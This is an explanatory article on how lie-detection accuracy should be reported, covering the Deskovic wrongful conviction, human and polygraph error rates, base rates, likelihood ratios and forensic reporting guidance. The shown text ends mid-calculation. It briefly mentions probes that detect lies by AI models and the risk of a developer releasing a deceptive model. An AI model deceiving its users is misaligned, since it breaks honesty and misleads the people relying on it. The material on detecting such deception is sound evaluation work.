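# Reporting lie-detection results for the decisions that depend on them

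## What do lie-detection studies measure, and who acts on their results?

Lie detection means using a speaker's words, behaviour or bodily reactions to try to tell whether a statement is a lie. Police officers and jurors do it without equipment, polygraph examiners use sensors, and researchers have recently tried to apply it to statements by AI models. Studies usually report the share of statements that a method classifies correctly, but people who act on a result must decide what to do about a single statement.

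In January 1990 Jeffrey Deskovic, a sixteen-year-old in Peekskill, New York, told a detective that he had not killed his classmate Angela Correa, and the detective called him a liar. *Report on the Conviction of Jeffrey Deskovic* (Snyder, McQuillan and colleagues, 2007), a review for the county's district attorney, describes what followed. Deskovic took a polygraph test two weeks later, and the examiner acknowledged at trial that the goal had been to get a confession. After hours of questioning in a small room, the examiner told Deskovic that he had failed. Deskovic then confessed to a detective, and the police arrested him. In March the police learned that DNA analysis had excluded him as the source of the semen in the victim's body. The prosecution went ahead, a jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to fifteen years to life. A new district attorney finally agreed in 2006 to run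 the DNA profile through the official databases. It matched a man already serving a life sentence for another murder, who then confessed. Deskovic was 33 when the court dismissed the case.

No eyewitness or physical evidence tied Deskovic to the crime, so the detectives relied heavily on their own reading of his denials. They could not know from the word "failed" how often truthful sixteen-year-olds fail such a test, or how much one failure should change their minds. Their own impressions were no more reliable. Knowable Magazine's *The truth about lying* recounts that detectives thought Deskovic too distraught to be innocent, while police on Long Island disbelieved seventeen-year-old Marty Tankleff because he seemed too calm after his parents were killed. Tankleff spent 17 years in prison before he was exonerated.

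### Lies, errors and guilt

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition, in which a person lies by telling someone else something he believes is false, intending them to believe it. A witness who misremembers the colour of a car says something false but does not lie. A true statement can also be a lie under this definition. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery to look for a comrade. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade turns out to be there.

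Such cases are rare, and for most purposes a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes false. Labeling a statement as a lie therefore requires knowing what the speaker believed as well as what happened. This is easy when an experimenter has told the speaker to lie, but hard in almost any other setting. The definition also leaves out some deception. Suppose Mary went on a date with her former boyfriend last night, and John asks whether she has seen him this week. If she answers truthfully that he has been ill for two weeks, she may mislead John without lying.

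Even a perfect lie detector would show only whether a particular answer was a lie, and an investigator would still have to work out whether the suspect was guilty. An innocent suspect may lie about where he was to hide an affair, and a guilty one may describe most of his day truthfully. The wording of the question also matters. "Did you see the victim on Monday?" has a clear true answer. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contrasts such questions with the generic ones that agencies ask employees in security screening, such as whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person. An employee with a scrupulous memory may answer one of these generic questions truthfully and still believe that he is lying.

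### How researchers run the experiments

Experimenters know who lied because they decide who will lie. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview*, Curci, Lanciano and colleagues (2019) recorded interviews with twenty Italian volunteers, ten who lied and ten who told the truth. Fifty other volunteers each watched ten randomly chosen recordings and judged who was lying. The researchers could score every judgement because they had the ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who had lied.

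*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents, the earliest from 1941, and remains the usual reference for how well people detect lies. In the typical study, about 41 judges assessed 16 messages, each from a different speaker and lasting about 52 seconds. Most judges were students, and none knew the speakers beforehand. Of the 384 separate groups of judges, 343 saw exactly as many lies as truths.

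The design tests only one part of real lie detection, which is what a stranger can tell from a short statement on the spot. Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch lies that way. In research cited by Bond and DePaulo, people who described how they had discovered a lie mostly mentioned physical evidence or what third parties told them, and the discovery often took days, weeks or months.

Researchers can put other methods in the judge's place and keep the rest of the design:

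- **Unaided judgement.** A person watches or listens and decides. Many people rely on signs such as averted eyes or fidgeting, but *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* concludes that decades of work have turned up no reliable non-verbal sign.
- **The polygraph.** The instrument records heart rate and other bodily processes while an examiner asks questions. In a comparison question test, the examiner compares reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to broader questions that should trouble an innocent person more, for instance whether he has ever cheated anyone. In a concealed information test, the examiner reads out several possible details of the crime, only one of them correct, and looks for a stronger reaction to the correct one.
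- **Content analysis of statements.** A trained rater scores an account for features that researchers expect more often in memories of real events, such as rich detail or reproduced conversation. Criteria-based content analysis is the best-known scheme.
- **Automated text classifiers.** A program learns from labelled examples which words and patterns go with lies, and then scores new statements.
- **Detectors for AI models.** These score a model's statements using its text, its answers to follow-up questions or its internal activity, which a small classifier called a probe reads. Researchers are often less sure which of a model's statements are lies than they are with volunteers.

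These methods measure different things. The polygraph measures bodily arousal, and the National Research Council stressed that fear of being disbelieved can produce the same reactions in a truthful person. A concealed information test measures knowledge, so it works only if an innocent person could not have learned the details being tested. Deskovic's prosecutors made the same kind of inference without a machine when they argued that he knew things only the killer could know. Snyder and colleagues reasoned that, since he was innocent, either the police had given him those details or their questioning around the school had made them common knowledge.

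### The four possible outcomes

Whatever the method, each statement is either a lie or the truth and is judged to be one or the other, which gives four possible outcomes. Across 24,483 judges, Bond and DePaulo found that people are right about 54% of the time on average. In the 207 groups of judges for which they could calculate accuracy separately for lies and truths, people correctly classified 47.55% of lies and 61.34% of truths (later authors usually quote 47% and 61%). Applied to 1,000 statements, half of them lies, these rates give the following counts.

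| | Lies | Truthful statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says "lie" | 238 | 193 | 431 |
| Judge says "truth" | 262 | 307 | 569 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, hit rate or recall, is the share of lies that a method calls lies. Here it is 238 of 500, or 48%, so the average judge misses more than half of the lies. The false positive rate is the share of truthful statements that a method calls lies, here 193 of 500, or 39%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a "lie" verdict. It is about 1.2, which means the judge is only slightly more likely to say "lie" about a lie than about a truthful statement.

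Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. In the table, it is (238 + 307) / 1,000, or about 54%. It depends on the base rate, the share of lies among all the cases to which someone applies the method. Researchers use a base rate of 50% in the laboratory for convenience. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, cites evidence that most people tell the truth most of the time. If only 5% of the statements were lies, the same judges would be right about 61% of the time, because they judge truths more accurately than lies. A judge who believed everybody would then be right 95% of the time but catch no lies. The predictive value of a "lie" verdict, the probability that it is correct, also depends on the base rate. It is 238 out of 431 in the table and falls as lies become rarer.

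Balanced accuracy removes this dependence by averaging the true positive rate and the share of truths correctly judged true. The judge who believes everybody then scores 0.5, which is chance, whatever the mix of lies and truths. Bond and DePaulo computed their "percentage correct" this way, so their 54% is a balanced accuracy. But balanced accuracy doesn't show which error a method tends to make. Sporer and Ulatowska (2021), in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, therefore ask researchers to report accuracy on lies, accuracy on truths and overall accuracy, and to state the proportions when a study uses unequal numbers of lies and truths.

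### Suspicion and skill

The balance between the two errors depends partly on how suspicious the judge is. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled, groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths correlated at -0.53). Bond and DePaulo concluded that the studies differed mainly in how readily judges said "lie", and much less in how well judges could tell lies from truths.

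With an instrument that produces a score, that bar is an explicit number, the threshold, and moving it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. The National Research Council worked through an example with a hypothetical polygraph test, deliberately made more accurate than the evidence supports. At one threshold, the test catches 80% of liars and wrongly fails 16% of truthful people. At a stricter threshold, the same test wrongly fails only about 0.4% of truthful people but catches only 20% of liars. Researchers who report one accuracy figure at one threshold have already chosen a balance between these errors, often without saying why.

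Researchers describe a test across all its thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hypothetical polygraph has an AUROC of 0.90. The human average corresponds to roughly 0.57, assuming that judges' impressions of lies and of truths follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC helps in comparing methods, but nobody can act on it until someone picks a threshold.

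These studies give little sign that the human average hides some very good lie detectors. Results for single groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73% correct, but the extremes came from small studies, where luck matters more. After allowing for sampling error, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the real spread between studies was about 4.5 percentage points. Professionals such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists did no better than other people in the 19 studies where both groups judged the same messages. The small average advantage over chance is real, and it is not a weak effect by the standards of social psychology, but it is far too small to justify a decision about one person.

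Suspects are at a further disadvantage because speakers with a reason to want to be believed were judged truthful less often, in 53% of judgements against 57% for speakers with nothing at stake. Bond and DePaulo suggest that liars and honest people both show their fear of being disbelieved. The gap shrinks to under two points after they adjust for other differences between the studies, so the effect may be slight.

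### Who acts on the result

An investigator must decide whether to pursue someone. If she mistakes a true denial for a lie, she pursues the wrong person and may stop looking for the right one, as happened in Peekskill, where all investigation stopped after the confession. If she believes a lie, she may drop the lead that would have solved the case.

Prosecutors decide whether to charge someone, and courts decide whether to convict. If they disbelieve a truthful denial, an innocent person can go to prison while the offender stays free, and if they believe a false one, a guilty person can go free.

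"Release" here means either paroling a prisoner or putting an AI model into use. A parole authority that wrongly believes a prisoner may expose other people to harm, and one that wrongly disbelieves him keeps someone locked up who could safely have been released. An AI developer that misses a lie can end up giving users a deceptive system, while a false alarm can lead it to hold back an honest one or retrain it needlessly.

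## Why can a fairly accurate test be wrong about most of the people it flags?

When someone fails a polygraph test, an investigator wants to know how likely it is that the person lied. The true positive rate is the chance that a liar fails. These two probabilities can be far apart because some truthful people also fail, and when liars are rare, many more truthful people than liars take the test.

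### Suspects and employees

The National Research Council compared two imaginary groups of 10,000 people. One consists of criminal suspects, 5,000 of them guilty, and the other of employees in national security organisations, 10 of them spies. The council assumed that everyone takes a polygraph with an AUROC of 0.90, a deliberately optimistic figure.

At the looser of its two thresholds, the test catches 80% of liars and wrongly fails 16% of truthful people. Among the suspects, 4,000 of the 5,000 who are guilty fail, as do 800 of the 5,000 who are innocent, so 83% of the 4,800 failures are correct. Among the employees, 8 of the 10 spies fail, along with about 1,600 of the 9,990 others, so about one in 200 of the employees who fail is a spy.

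The stricter threshold (20% and about 0.4%) improves the figures for both groups and still leaves them far apart.

| Group and threshold | Guilty people who fail | Innocent people who fail | Guilty share of those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects, looser | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |
| Suspects, stricter | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| Employees, looser | 8 | about 1,600 | 0.5% |
| Employees, stricter | 2 | about 40 | 5% |

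So between 83 and 98% of the suspects who fail are guilty, while between 95 and 99.5% of the employees who fail are innocent of spying. The test is the same, and a truthful employee is as likely to fail it as a truthful suspect. The results differ because the employee group has twice as many truthful people and only a five-hundredth as many liars.

The same calculation works for any test. Write TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate and b for the base rate. In a group of N people, b × N are liars, and the test catches TPR × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N people are truthful, and the test wrongly fails FPR × (1 − b) × N of them. The predictive value of a "lie" verdict is the number of liars caught divided by the number of people who fail, and N cancels out:

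predictive value = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

This is a form of Bayes' theorem. At the looser threshold, the probability that an employee who fails is a spy is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or 0.5%. For spies to make up even half of those who fail, a test that caught 8 of the 10 spies could fail no more than 8 of the 9,990 innocent employees. Its false positive rate would have to be below 0.1%, instead of 16%.

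A pass has a predictive value too. At the looser threshold, an employee who passes has about a 99.98% chance of not being a spy, but that chance was already 99.9% before the test. At the stricter threshold, 8 of the 10 spies pass. The National Research Council nevertheless found a widespread belief in several federal agencies that someone who passes is cleared. It thought the FBI agent Robert Hanssen would probably have gone undetected until he had done considerable damage, even if he had taken such a test three times in his 15 years of spying.

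Testing fewer people does not by itself make a failed test more reliable. In 2002 a commission led by the former FBI director William Webster recommended polygraph tests only for the personnel who might pose the greatest risk, and claimed that this would minimise the risk of false positives. It would reduce the number of false positives, but as the National Research Council pointed out, each truthful person tested would be as likely to fail as before, and each failure as likely to be false. The predictive value would rise only if spies were more common in the smaller group, and the people with the most damaging secrets are not necessarily the most likely to be spies.

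Criminal suspects are different because the police normally have some reason to suspect them before the test, so the base rate is usually above 10%. The reason has to be good, though. If detectives single out a teenager because he seems too upset, and people read demeanour only slightly better than chance, the detectives' suspicion barely raises the probability that he is guilty.

### The false positive index

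The National Research Council expresses the trade-off as the false positive index, the number of truthful people who fail for each liar caught. The index is about 200 for the employees at the looser threshold and 0.2 for the suspects. It equals (FPR / TPR) × (1 − b) / b. The predictive value is 1 / (1 + index), so an index of 1 means that half of the people who fail are truthful.

A less generous example is a test with an AUROC of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the liars. If detectives use it on suspects who, on other evidence, have a 50% chance of being guilty, the index is 0.23 and a "lie" verdict is right 81% of the time. If an agency uses it to screen employees, 1 in 1,000 of whom is hiding something serious, the index is 232 and the verdict is right 0.4% of the time. An appendix by the National Research Council gives the index for tests of different quality, here with the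 threshold set to catch half of the liars.

| Base rate | AUROC 0.90 | AUROC 0.80 | AUROC 0.70 | AUROC 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.0 | 23 | 41 | 54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 232 | 411 | 545 |

The base rate matters far more than the quality of the test. The index rises about a thousandfold from the top of any column to the bottom, but only about eightfold from the best test to the worst, which is hardly better than an average person at detecting lies. A stricter threshold helps somewhat, but the test then misses more liars. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the best test has an index of 208 if it catches 80% of liars and 20 if it catches only 20% of them. These figures assume that liars' and truth-tellers' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The National Research Council warned readers not to take them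 literally, though it thought no credible alternative would change their order of magnitude.

Most alarms can be false even when liars are less rare than spies. iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded project to screen travellers at land borders, partly by analysing their facial movements while they answered questions. Its developers reported that the lie detector caught 73.66% of lies and correctly passed 75.55% of truths. In *The politics of deceptive borders*, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) applied these rates to 1,000 travellers, assuming that 5% would lie. The system would catch about 37 of the 50 liars and flag about 232 of the 950 truthful travellers, so only about one flagged traveller in seven would be lying. The real share could well be lower, because the developers measured these rates on 32 people playing roles in a laboratory.

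A test is right about a larger share of the people it flags when guilt is more common among the people screened. The National Research Council gave the example of the hundreds of detainees captured in Afghanistan in late 2001, a sizable proportion of whom may have belonged to Al Qaeda. If the proportion were 10%, the hypothetical polygraph with an AUROC of 0.90, set to catch 80% of members, would wrongly fail about two people for each member it caught. An interrogator could still use the list of people who failed, although most of them would not be members.

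### Why accuracy changes with the base rate

As lies become rarer, the average human judge is right more often, but a growing share of his "lie" verdicts are wrong. By Bond and DePaulo's figures, he correctly judges 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so when half of the statements are lies, 55% of his "lie" verdicts are correct. If only 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, he catches 47 of them and correctly believes 549 of the 900 truths. His accuracy rises from 54% to about 60%, though always saying "truth" would score 90%. But he also disbelieves 351 truthful statements, so only 47 of his 398 "lie" verdicts, or 12%, are correct.

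The communication researchers Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine turned this relationship into a model in 2001. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine gives overall accuracy as the accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus the accuracy on lies times the share of lies. For the example above, that is 0.61 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.1, or 59.6%. Accuracy plotted against the share of truths forms a straight line, which here rises from 47% when every statement is a lie to 61% when none is. It rises because people tend to believe what they hear and so judge truths more accurately than lies. Levine calls this difference the veracity effect and concludes that findings about accuracy at one base rate do not carry over to another.

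The formula must hold if the two separate accuracies stay fixed, but they might not, since people who hear many lies might become more suspicious. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues tested this by varying the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of truths, both for judges who took part in the interaction and for those who only watched. The average correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the share of truths completely determined each judge's accuracy.

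A test's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on truths may be less stable outside the laboratory. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that asking people to judge honesty makes them consider that someone might be lying, and that without such a prompt they catch almost no lies in real time. Since more suspicious judges catch more lies but disbelieve more truths, an interviewer who moves from questioning suspects to vetting job applicants may change both of her error rates along with the base rate. If so, someone would have to measure the error rates again as well as update the base rate in the formula.

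Twitchell and Fuller (2019), in *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems*, objected that many papers introducing such systems compare techniques without considering how common deception is (the base rate) or the consequences of errors. They reworked the assessment to include both, using theoretical arguments and an example with real data. They found that when malicious intent is rare, leaving out the base rate makes a system seem more accurate, and so more useful, than it is.

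Accuracy rises as lies become rarer if a method does better on truths than on lies, as in the human figures, and falls if it does better on lies. A detector that caught 90% of lies and correctly passed 70% of truths would be right 80% of the time on a test set of half lies and half truths, but only about 70% of the time among people who almost never lied.

The hypothetical polygraph would classify 84% of the 10,000 employees correctly at the looser threshold and 99.5% at the stricter one. An agency that tested nobody and trusted everybody would be right about 99.9% of them but would catch no spies. Accuracy therefore cannot show whether the polygraph is worth using, because it counts a missed spy and a wrongly suspected employee as equally bad.

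### When nobody knows the base rate

All of these calculations need a base rate, but the National Research Council accepts that the actual rate is never known in any kind of screening. No agency can say how many spies it employs, for example. Critics can reasonably object that a predictive value calculated from a guessed base rate is also a guess. But an official who treats a failed test as probably correct has also assumed a base rate, without stating it.

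A rough upper limit on the base rate is often enough to argue against relying on a test. When the National Research Council wrote its report, the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even allowing for many undetected cases, the report concluded that the base rate of major threats in the security agencies was almost certainly far below 1%. Even if it were 1%, the hypothetical polygraph, set to catch 80% of spies, would wrongly fail 21 people for each spy it caught, so fewer than 5% of those who failed would be spies. At a lower base rate, that share would be even smaller.

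Where no useful limit is available, researchers can show the predictive value at every base rate. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* (Cohen, Starns and colleagues, 2020) does this for eyewitnesses who pick a suspect out of a police lineup. One example is a witness with a good memory, who would identify a guilty suspect 46% of the time and an innocent one 3% of the time. The probability that the identified suspect is guilty ranges from 0 to 1, depending on how many suspects are guilty to begin with. That range alone doesn't help a court, but one can also use the curve to find the base rate needed to reach a given probability of guilt. Under one proposal, proof beyond reasonable doubt means a probability of 95%. At least 55% of suspects in lineups must then be guilty for this identification to be sufficient. For a witness with a weaker memory,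 who would identify 31% of guilty suspects and 7% of innocent ones, the figure is 81%.

The same calculation shows how common lies must already be before a "lie" verdict reaches a given level of reliability.

| Method | Base rate at which a "lie" verdict is right half the time | Base rate at which it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average human judge | 45% | 94% |
| iBorderCtrl, at its developers' rates | 25% | 86% |
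| Hypothetical polygraph, looser threshold | 17% | 79% |
| Hypothetical polygraph, stricter threshold | 2% | 28% |

A detective may not know whether 20% or 40% of the people she questions are lying. But the first row shows that in either case, if she is no better than other people at detecting lies, she is more likely to be wrong than right when she thinks someone is lying.

In some settings, researchers can estimate the base rate from field data. A typical police lineup contains one suspect and five fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. If the lineup is fair and the suspect is innocent, witnesses should pick him no more often than any one filler, or about one pick in six. Witnesses pick guilty suspects more often and with more confidence. Wixted and colleagues used this difference to estimate how many suspects are guilty without knowing which. They assumed that each face matches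 the witness's memory to some degree, usually more closely for a guilty suspect than for anybody else, and that the witness picks the closest match if it is close enough. They then looked for the share of guilty suspects that best fitted how often witnesses picked a suspect, a filler or nobody at each level of confidence. For robbery lineups in Houston, Texas, they estimated that about 35% of suspects were guilty. At that base rate, the probability that an identified suspect is guilty is about 90% if the witness with the good memory picked him and about 70% if the weaker witness did.

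Nobody can check the Houston figure directly, so Cohen and colleagues tried the method on 10,137 decisions from 13 experiments, without giving the model the data on which suspects were guilty. The estimate was close to the true figure of about 52%. They also drew repeated samples of 1,000 decisions in which between 20% and 80% of the suspects were guilty. At each base rate, the middle 80% of the estimates spanned 15 to 20 percentage points. When few suspects were guilty, as in Houston, the method tended to overestimate both the base rate and the probability that an identified suspect was guilty. For lineups in which the fillers did not resemble the suspect, it put the base rate near 100% regardless of the true rate. If the culprit had shown a weapon, the estimates were much too low.

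The method works because the police know that the fillers are innocent. An ordinary "lie" or "truth" verdict on one statement has no such comparison. The incorrect details in a concealed information test resemble fillers, so they might provide one, as long as the correct detail does not stand out to an innocent person.

With other tests, an agency could try to estimate how many people are lying from the share who fail. Suppose that 20% of its staff fail a test that catches 80% of liars and wrongly fails 16% of truthful people. Then about 6% of the staff are lying. But if the test actually fails 20% of truthful people, the agency would see the same result even if nobody were lying. When few people are lying, the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on how precisely the agency knows the test's false positive rate among its own staff.

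## How should the weight of a single result be stated?

A polygraph examiner can find out how often liars and truthful people fail his test, but he has no special knowledge of how many of the people he tests are lying. The detective who sends them to him knows more about that, because she has seen the other evidence. Forensic scientists have the same problem when they find broken glass on a suspect's pullover, and they usually divide the work. The expert reports how probable the finding is under each of two competing accounts of the case, known as propositions. The detective, judge or juror then combines those probabilities with what they already believe.

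### Combining a result with the other evidence

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that someone is lying divided by the probability that he is truthful. A 20% probability of lying equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

Before the test, the probability that a person is lying and will fail is P(lying) × P(fails if lying). The probability that he is truthful and will fail is P(truthful) × P(fails if truthful). Once he has failed, these are the only two possibilities left, and dividing one by the other gives the new odds:

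P(lying if he failed) / P(truthful if he failed) = [P(fails if lying) / P(fails if truthful)] × [P(lying) / P(truthful)]

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The prior odds are the odds before the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. For a failed test, the likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

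Take the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph at its looser threshold, which 80% of liars and 16% of truthful people fail. The ratio is 5. A detective who thought there was a 20% chance that the suspect was lying should move from odds of 0.25 to odds of 1.25, or 56%. A colleague who started at 50% should move to 83%. They disagree about the suspect, but they can use the same figure for the test. (The false positive index is the posterior odds turned upside down.)

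The statistician I. J. Good showed that, under mild assumptions, only the ratio of the two probabilities, or a function of it, can measure the strength of a result. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* recounts this finding. The difference between the probabilities, for example, can change when nothing new has been learned about the suspect. If the examiner also tosses a coin and reports that the suspect failed and the coin came up heads, both probabilities halve, and so does their difference. The ratio stays at 5, as it should, because the coin toss is irrelevant to whether the suspect lied.

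The division of work also keeps experts within their expertise. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"* explains that the prior odds depend on all the evidence outside the expert's field, so an expert who gives posterior odds goes beyond that expertise.

If liars are five times as likely as truthful people to fail, someone who failed is five times as likely to be lying as to be truthful only if the prior odds are even. For the employees screened for spying, the prior odds were only about 1 to 200. People often misread the ratio by ignoring the prior odds. Lawyers call this mistake the transposed conditional or the prosecutor's fallacy, because it confuses the probability of the result given a lie with the probability of a lie given the result.

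Even very strong evidence can leave a conclusion unlikely. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives the example of a bullet comparison with a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If the police found the gun by searching a database of 100,000 equally likely guns, the posterior odds that it fired the bullet are only about 1 to 10.

### Ratios for "lie" and "truth" verdicts

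Every verdict, including "truth", has a likelihood ratio. The table gives the ratios for the methods in the previous sections, including 1.2 (0.47 / 0.39) for the average human judge.

| Method | "Lie" verdict: times more probable for a liar | "Truth" verdict: times more probable for a truthful person |
|---|---|---|
| Average human judge | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| iBorderCtrl, at its developers' rates | 3.0 | 2.9 |
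| Test with an AUROC of 0.80, set to catch half of the liars | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Hypothetical polygraph, looser threshold | 5 | 4.2 |
| Hypothetical polygraph, stricter threshold | about 50 | 1.2 |

These ratios do not depend on the base rate. The test in the third row has a ratio of 4.3 for both suspects and employees, although a far larger share of its "lie" verdicts are correct among suspects. A researcher can therefore publish the ratio without knowing who will use the test. The ratio stays the same in a new setting only if the two error rates do, and Levine's work on suspicion suggests that a human judge's error rates may change.

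A test can also give strong evidence in one direction and almost none in the other. At the stricter threshold, failing the hypothetical polygraph multiplies the odds of lying by about 50, but passing it divides them by only 1.2. An agency that publishes a single accuracy figure hides this difference.

### What a verdict leaves out

An examiner who turns a score into a verdict discards information, because someone who barely crosses the threshold gets the same verdict as someone far above it.

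Suppose that truthful people's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that liars' scores follow the same curve shifted up by 1. This test has an AUROC of 0.76. The likelihood ratio of a particular score x is the height of the liars' curve at x divided by the height of the truthful people's curve:

exp(−(x − 1)² / 2) / exp(−x² / 2) = exp(x − 0.5)

A score of 0.5 is equally probable in both groups, so it doesn't help the examiner tell them apart. Each additional point multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.

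If the examiner sets the threshold at 2.33, only 1% of truthful people and about 9.2% of liars score above it, so a "lie" verdict has a ratio of 9.2. The "truth" verdict has a ratio of 0.92, so it is barely evidence.

| Score | Ratio for the score | Verdict | Ratio for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 | "truth" | 0.92 |
| 2.3 | 6.0 | "truth" | 0.92 |
| 2.4 | 6.7 | "lie" | 9.2 |
| 3.0 | 12 | "lie" | 9.2 |
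| 4.0 | 33 | "lie" | 9.2 |

Scores of 2.3 and 2.4 provide almost the same evidence of lying, but the examiner passes the person who scored 2.3 and fails the person who scored 2.4. The "lie" verdict also overstates the evidence against the second person, because its likelihood ratio of 9.2 is an average that includes much higher scores. If 10% of the people tested are lying, the verdict alone puts the probability that this person is lying at 51%, but the score puts it at 43%.

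Scores are harder to interpret than verdicts. A researcher needs only two proportions to find the likelihood ratio for a verdict, but for a score she needs to know the shape of the score distributions for both liars and truth-tellers. She will have little data at the extremes, where the ratios are largest.

### What forensic guidance requires

ENFSI, a network of more than 60 European forensic laboratories, published a guideline on evaluative reporting in 2015. Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, explain it to lawyers by comparing two sentences from practice. In one, an expert writes that glass on Mr S.'s clothes is "consistent with" a broken window. In the other, the expert writes that finding such glass is more likely if Mr S. broke the window than if he had nothing to do with it. The first sentence is unbalanced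 because it leaves out how often glass is found on people who have broken nothing. An examiner who writes that a suspect's reactions are "consistent with deception" makes the same mistake, since truthful people can also react that way.

The guideline therefore requires at least two propositions, normally one from the prosecution and one from the defence, and a conclusion stated as a likelihood ratio. The probabilities in the ratio can come from surveys, experiments or, if neither is available, the expert's experience, but the expert must say which source she used. If the parties have not provided clear propositions, the expert should report only what she observed.

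ISO 21043 is a newer international standard for the whole forensic process. Part 4 covers interpretation and part 5 covers reporting. In *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) advise laboratories on how to conform to it while using likelihood ratios and methods calibrated and validated under casework conditions. They present these requirements as part of their own approach, the forensic-data-science paradigm.

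The most detailed rules are in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which is guidance for England and Wales. It is broadly compatible with part 4 of the ISO standard but more specific in places. The guidance separates investigative opinions from evaluative ones. An expert giving an investigative opinion starts with a finding and lists possible explanations. For example, someone with gunshot residue on his hands may have fired a gun, stood near someone who did, or handled a recently fired gun. Such a list can help detectives decide what to check next, but the expert must make clear that it doesn't show how strongly the finding supports any of the explanations. An expert giving an evaluative opinion starts with two propositions that cannot both be true and asks how probable the finding is under each.

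A polygraph result can help investigators. If a suspect reacts strongly to a question about a knife, he may be lying, afraid of the accusation, or familiar with the knife for some innocent reason. Detectives could look into all three. But if a prosecutor wants to use the reaction as evidence that he lied, someone has to supply the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the reaction is if he lied than if he told the truth.

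The Forensic Science Regulator also ties the form of the answer to the quality of the data:

- With a large, relevant and reliable data set, the expert gives the ratio as a number, to two significant figures if it is 10 or more and to one if it is smaller.
- With limited data that another expert can inspect, she gives only the order of magnitude, together with a verbal expression.
- With nothing but experience, she uses words alone, and says that experts with different experience may disagree.

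On the verbal scale, when the ratio is between 1 and 3, the expert says that the findings do not help to decide between the propositions. From 3 to 10, the findings are "slightly more probable" under one proposition than the other, from 10 to 100 "more probable", and from 100 to 1,000 "much more probable". Nobody may convert these words back into a number. On this scale, the average person's opinion that someone is lying does not help. The hypothetical polygraph gives slight support at its looser threshold. iBorderCtrl's developers could claim a ratio exactly on the boundary between two bands, where the guidance leaves the wording to the expert's judgement.

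Before examining anything, the expert is also supposed to work out the likelihood ratio each possible outcome would give. If every outcome would give a ratio of about 1, she should tell the client that the method may not be able to address the question. Judging honesty from demeanour fails this check, because an average judge's verdict of "lie" or "truth" changes the odds by no more than about a fifth.

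The expert should warn readers against the transposed conditional. The Forensic Science Regulator supplies a paragraph for this, explaining that a finding can be more probable under one proposition than another without the first proposition being more likely to be true.

### Why lie detection fits awkwardly

Champod and colleagues list DNA, glass, firearms and voice recordings among the fields the ENFSI guideline targets, but not lie detection. The guideline's principles can still apply to lie detection, but three difficulties arise.

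The weight of a result depends on which question the expert is answering. In a burglary case that Champod and colleagues adapt from real events, someone smashed a shop window with a hammer. At the source level, which concerns where a trace came from, the blood on the window frame is more than a billion times more probable if it came from Mr S. than if it came from an unknown person. At the activity level, which concerns what somebody did, the DNA on the hammer's handle is about 400 times more probable if he handled the hammer than if someone else did and transferred his DNA to it. Whether he committed burglary is an offence-level question, which is for the court to decide. An expert must say which level she is addressing, because a juror who applied the billion-fold figure to the activity or the offence would be badly misled.

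"This statement is a lie" is a claim about what the speaker believed, and how closely it bears on the crime depends on what he said. If Mr S. says that he didn't smash the window, and he remembers that night clearly, his denial is a lie only if he smashed it. If he says that he was at home, he may be lying for another reason. *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence* cites the evidence scholar David Schum's principle that evidence of an event is not the same as the event. A failed test is evidence of a lie, and the lie is evidence about the crime, so the evidence can weaken at each step.

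Suppose that 90% of guilty suspects would lie about where they were, and so would 20% of innocent ones. With the hypothetical polygraph at its looser threshold, the probabilities of failing are:

if guilty: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.736

if innocent: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.288
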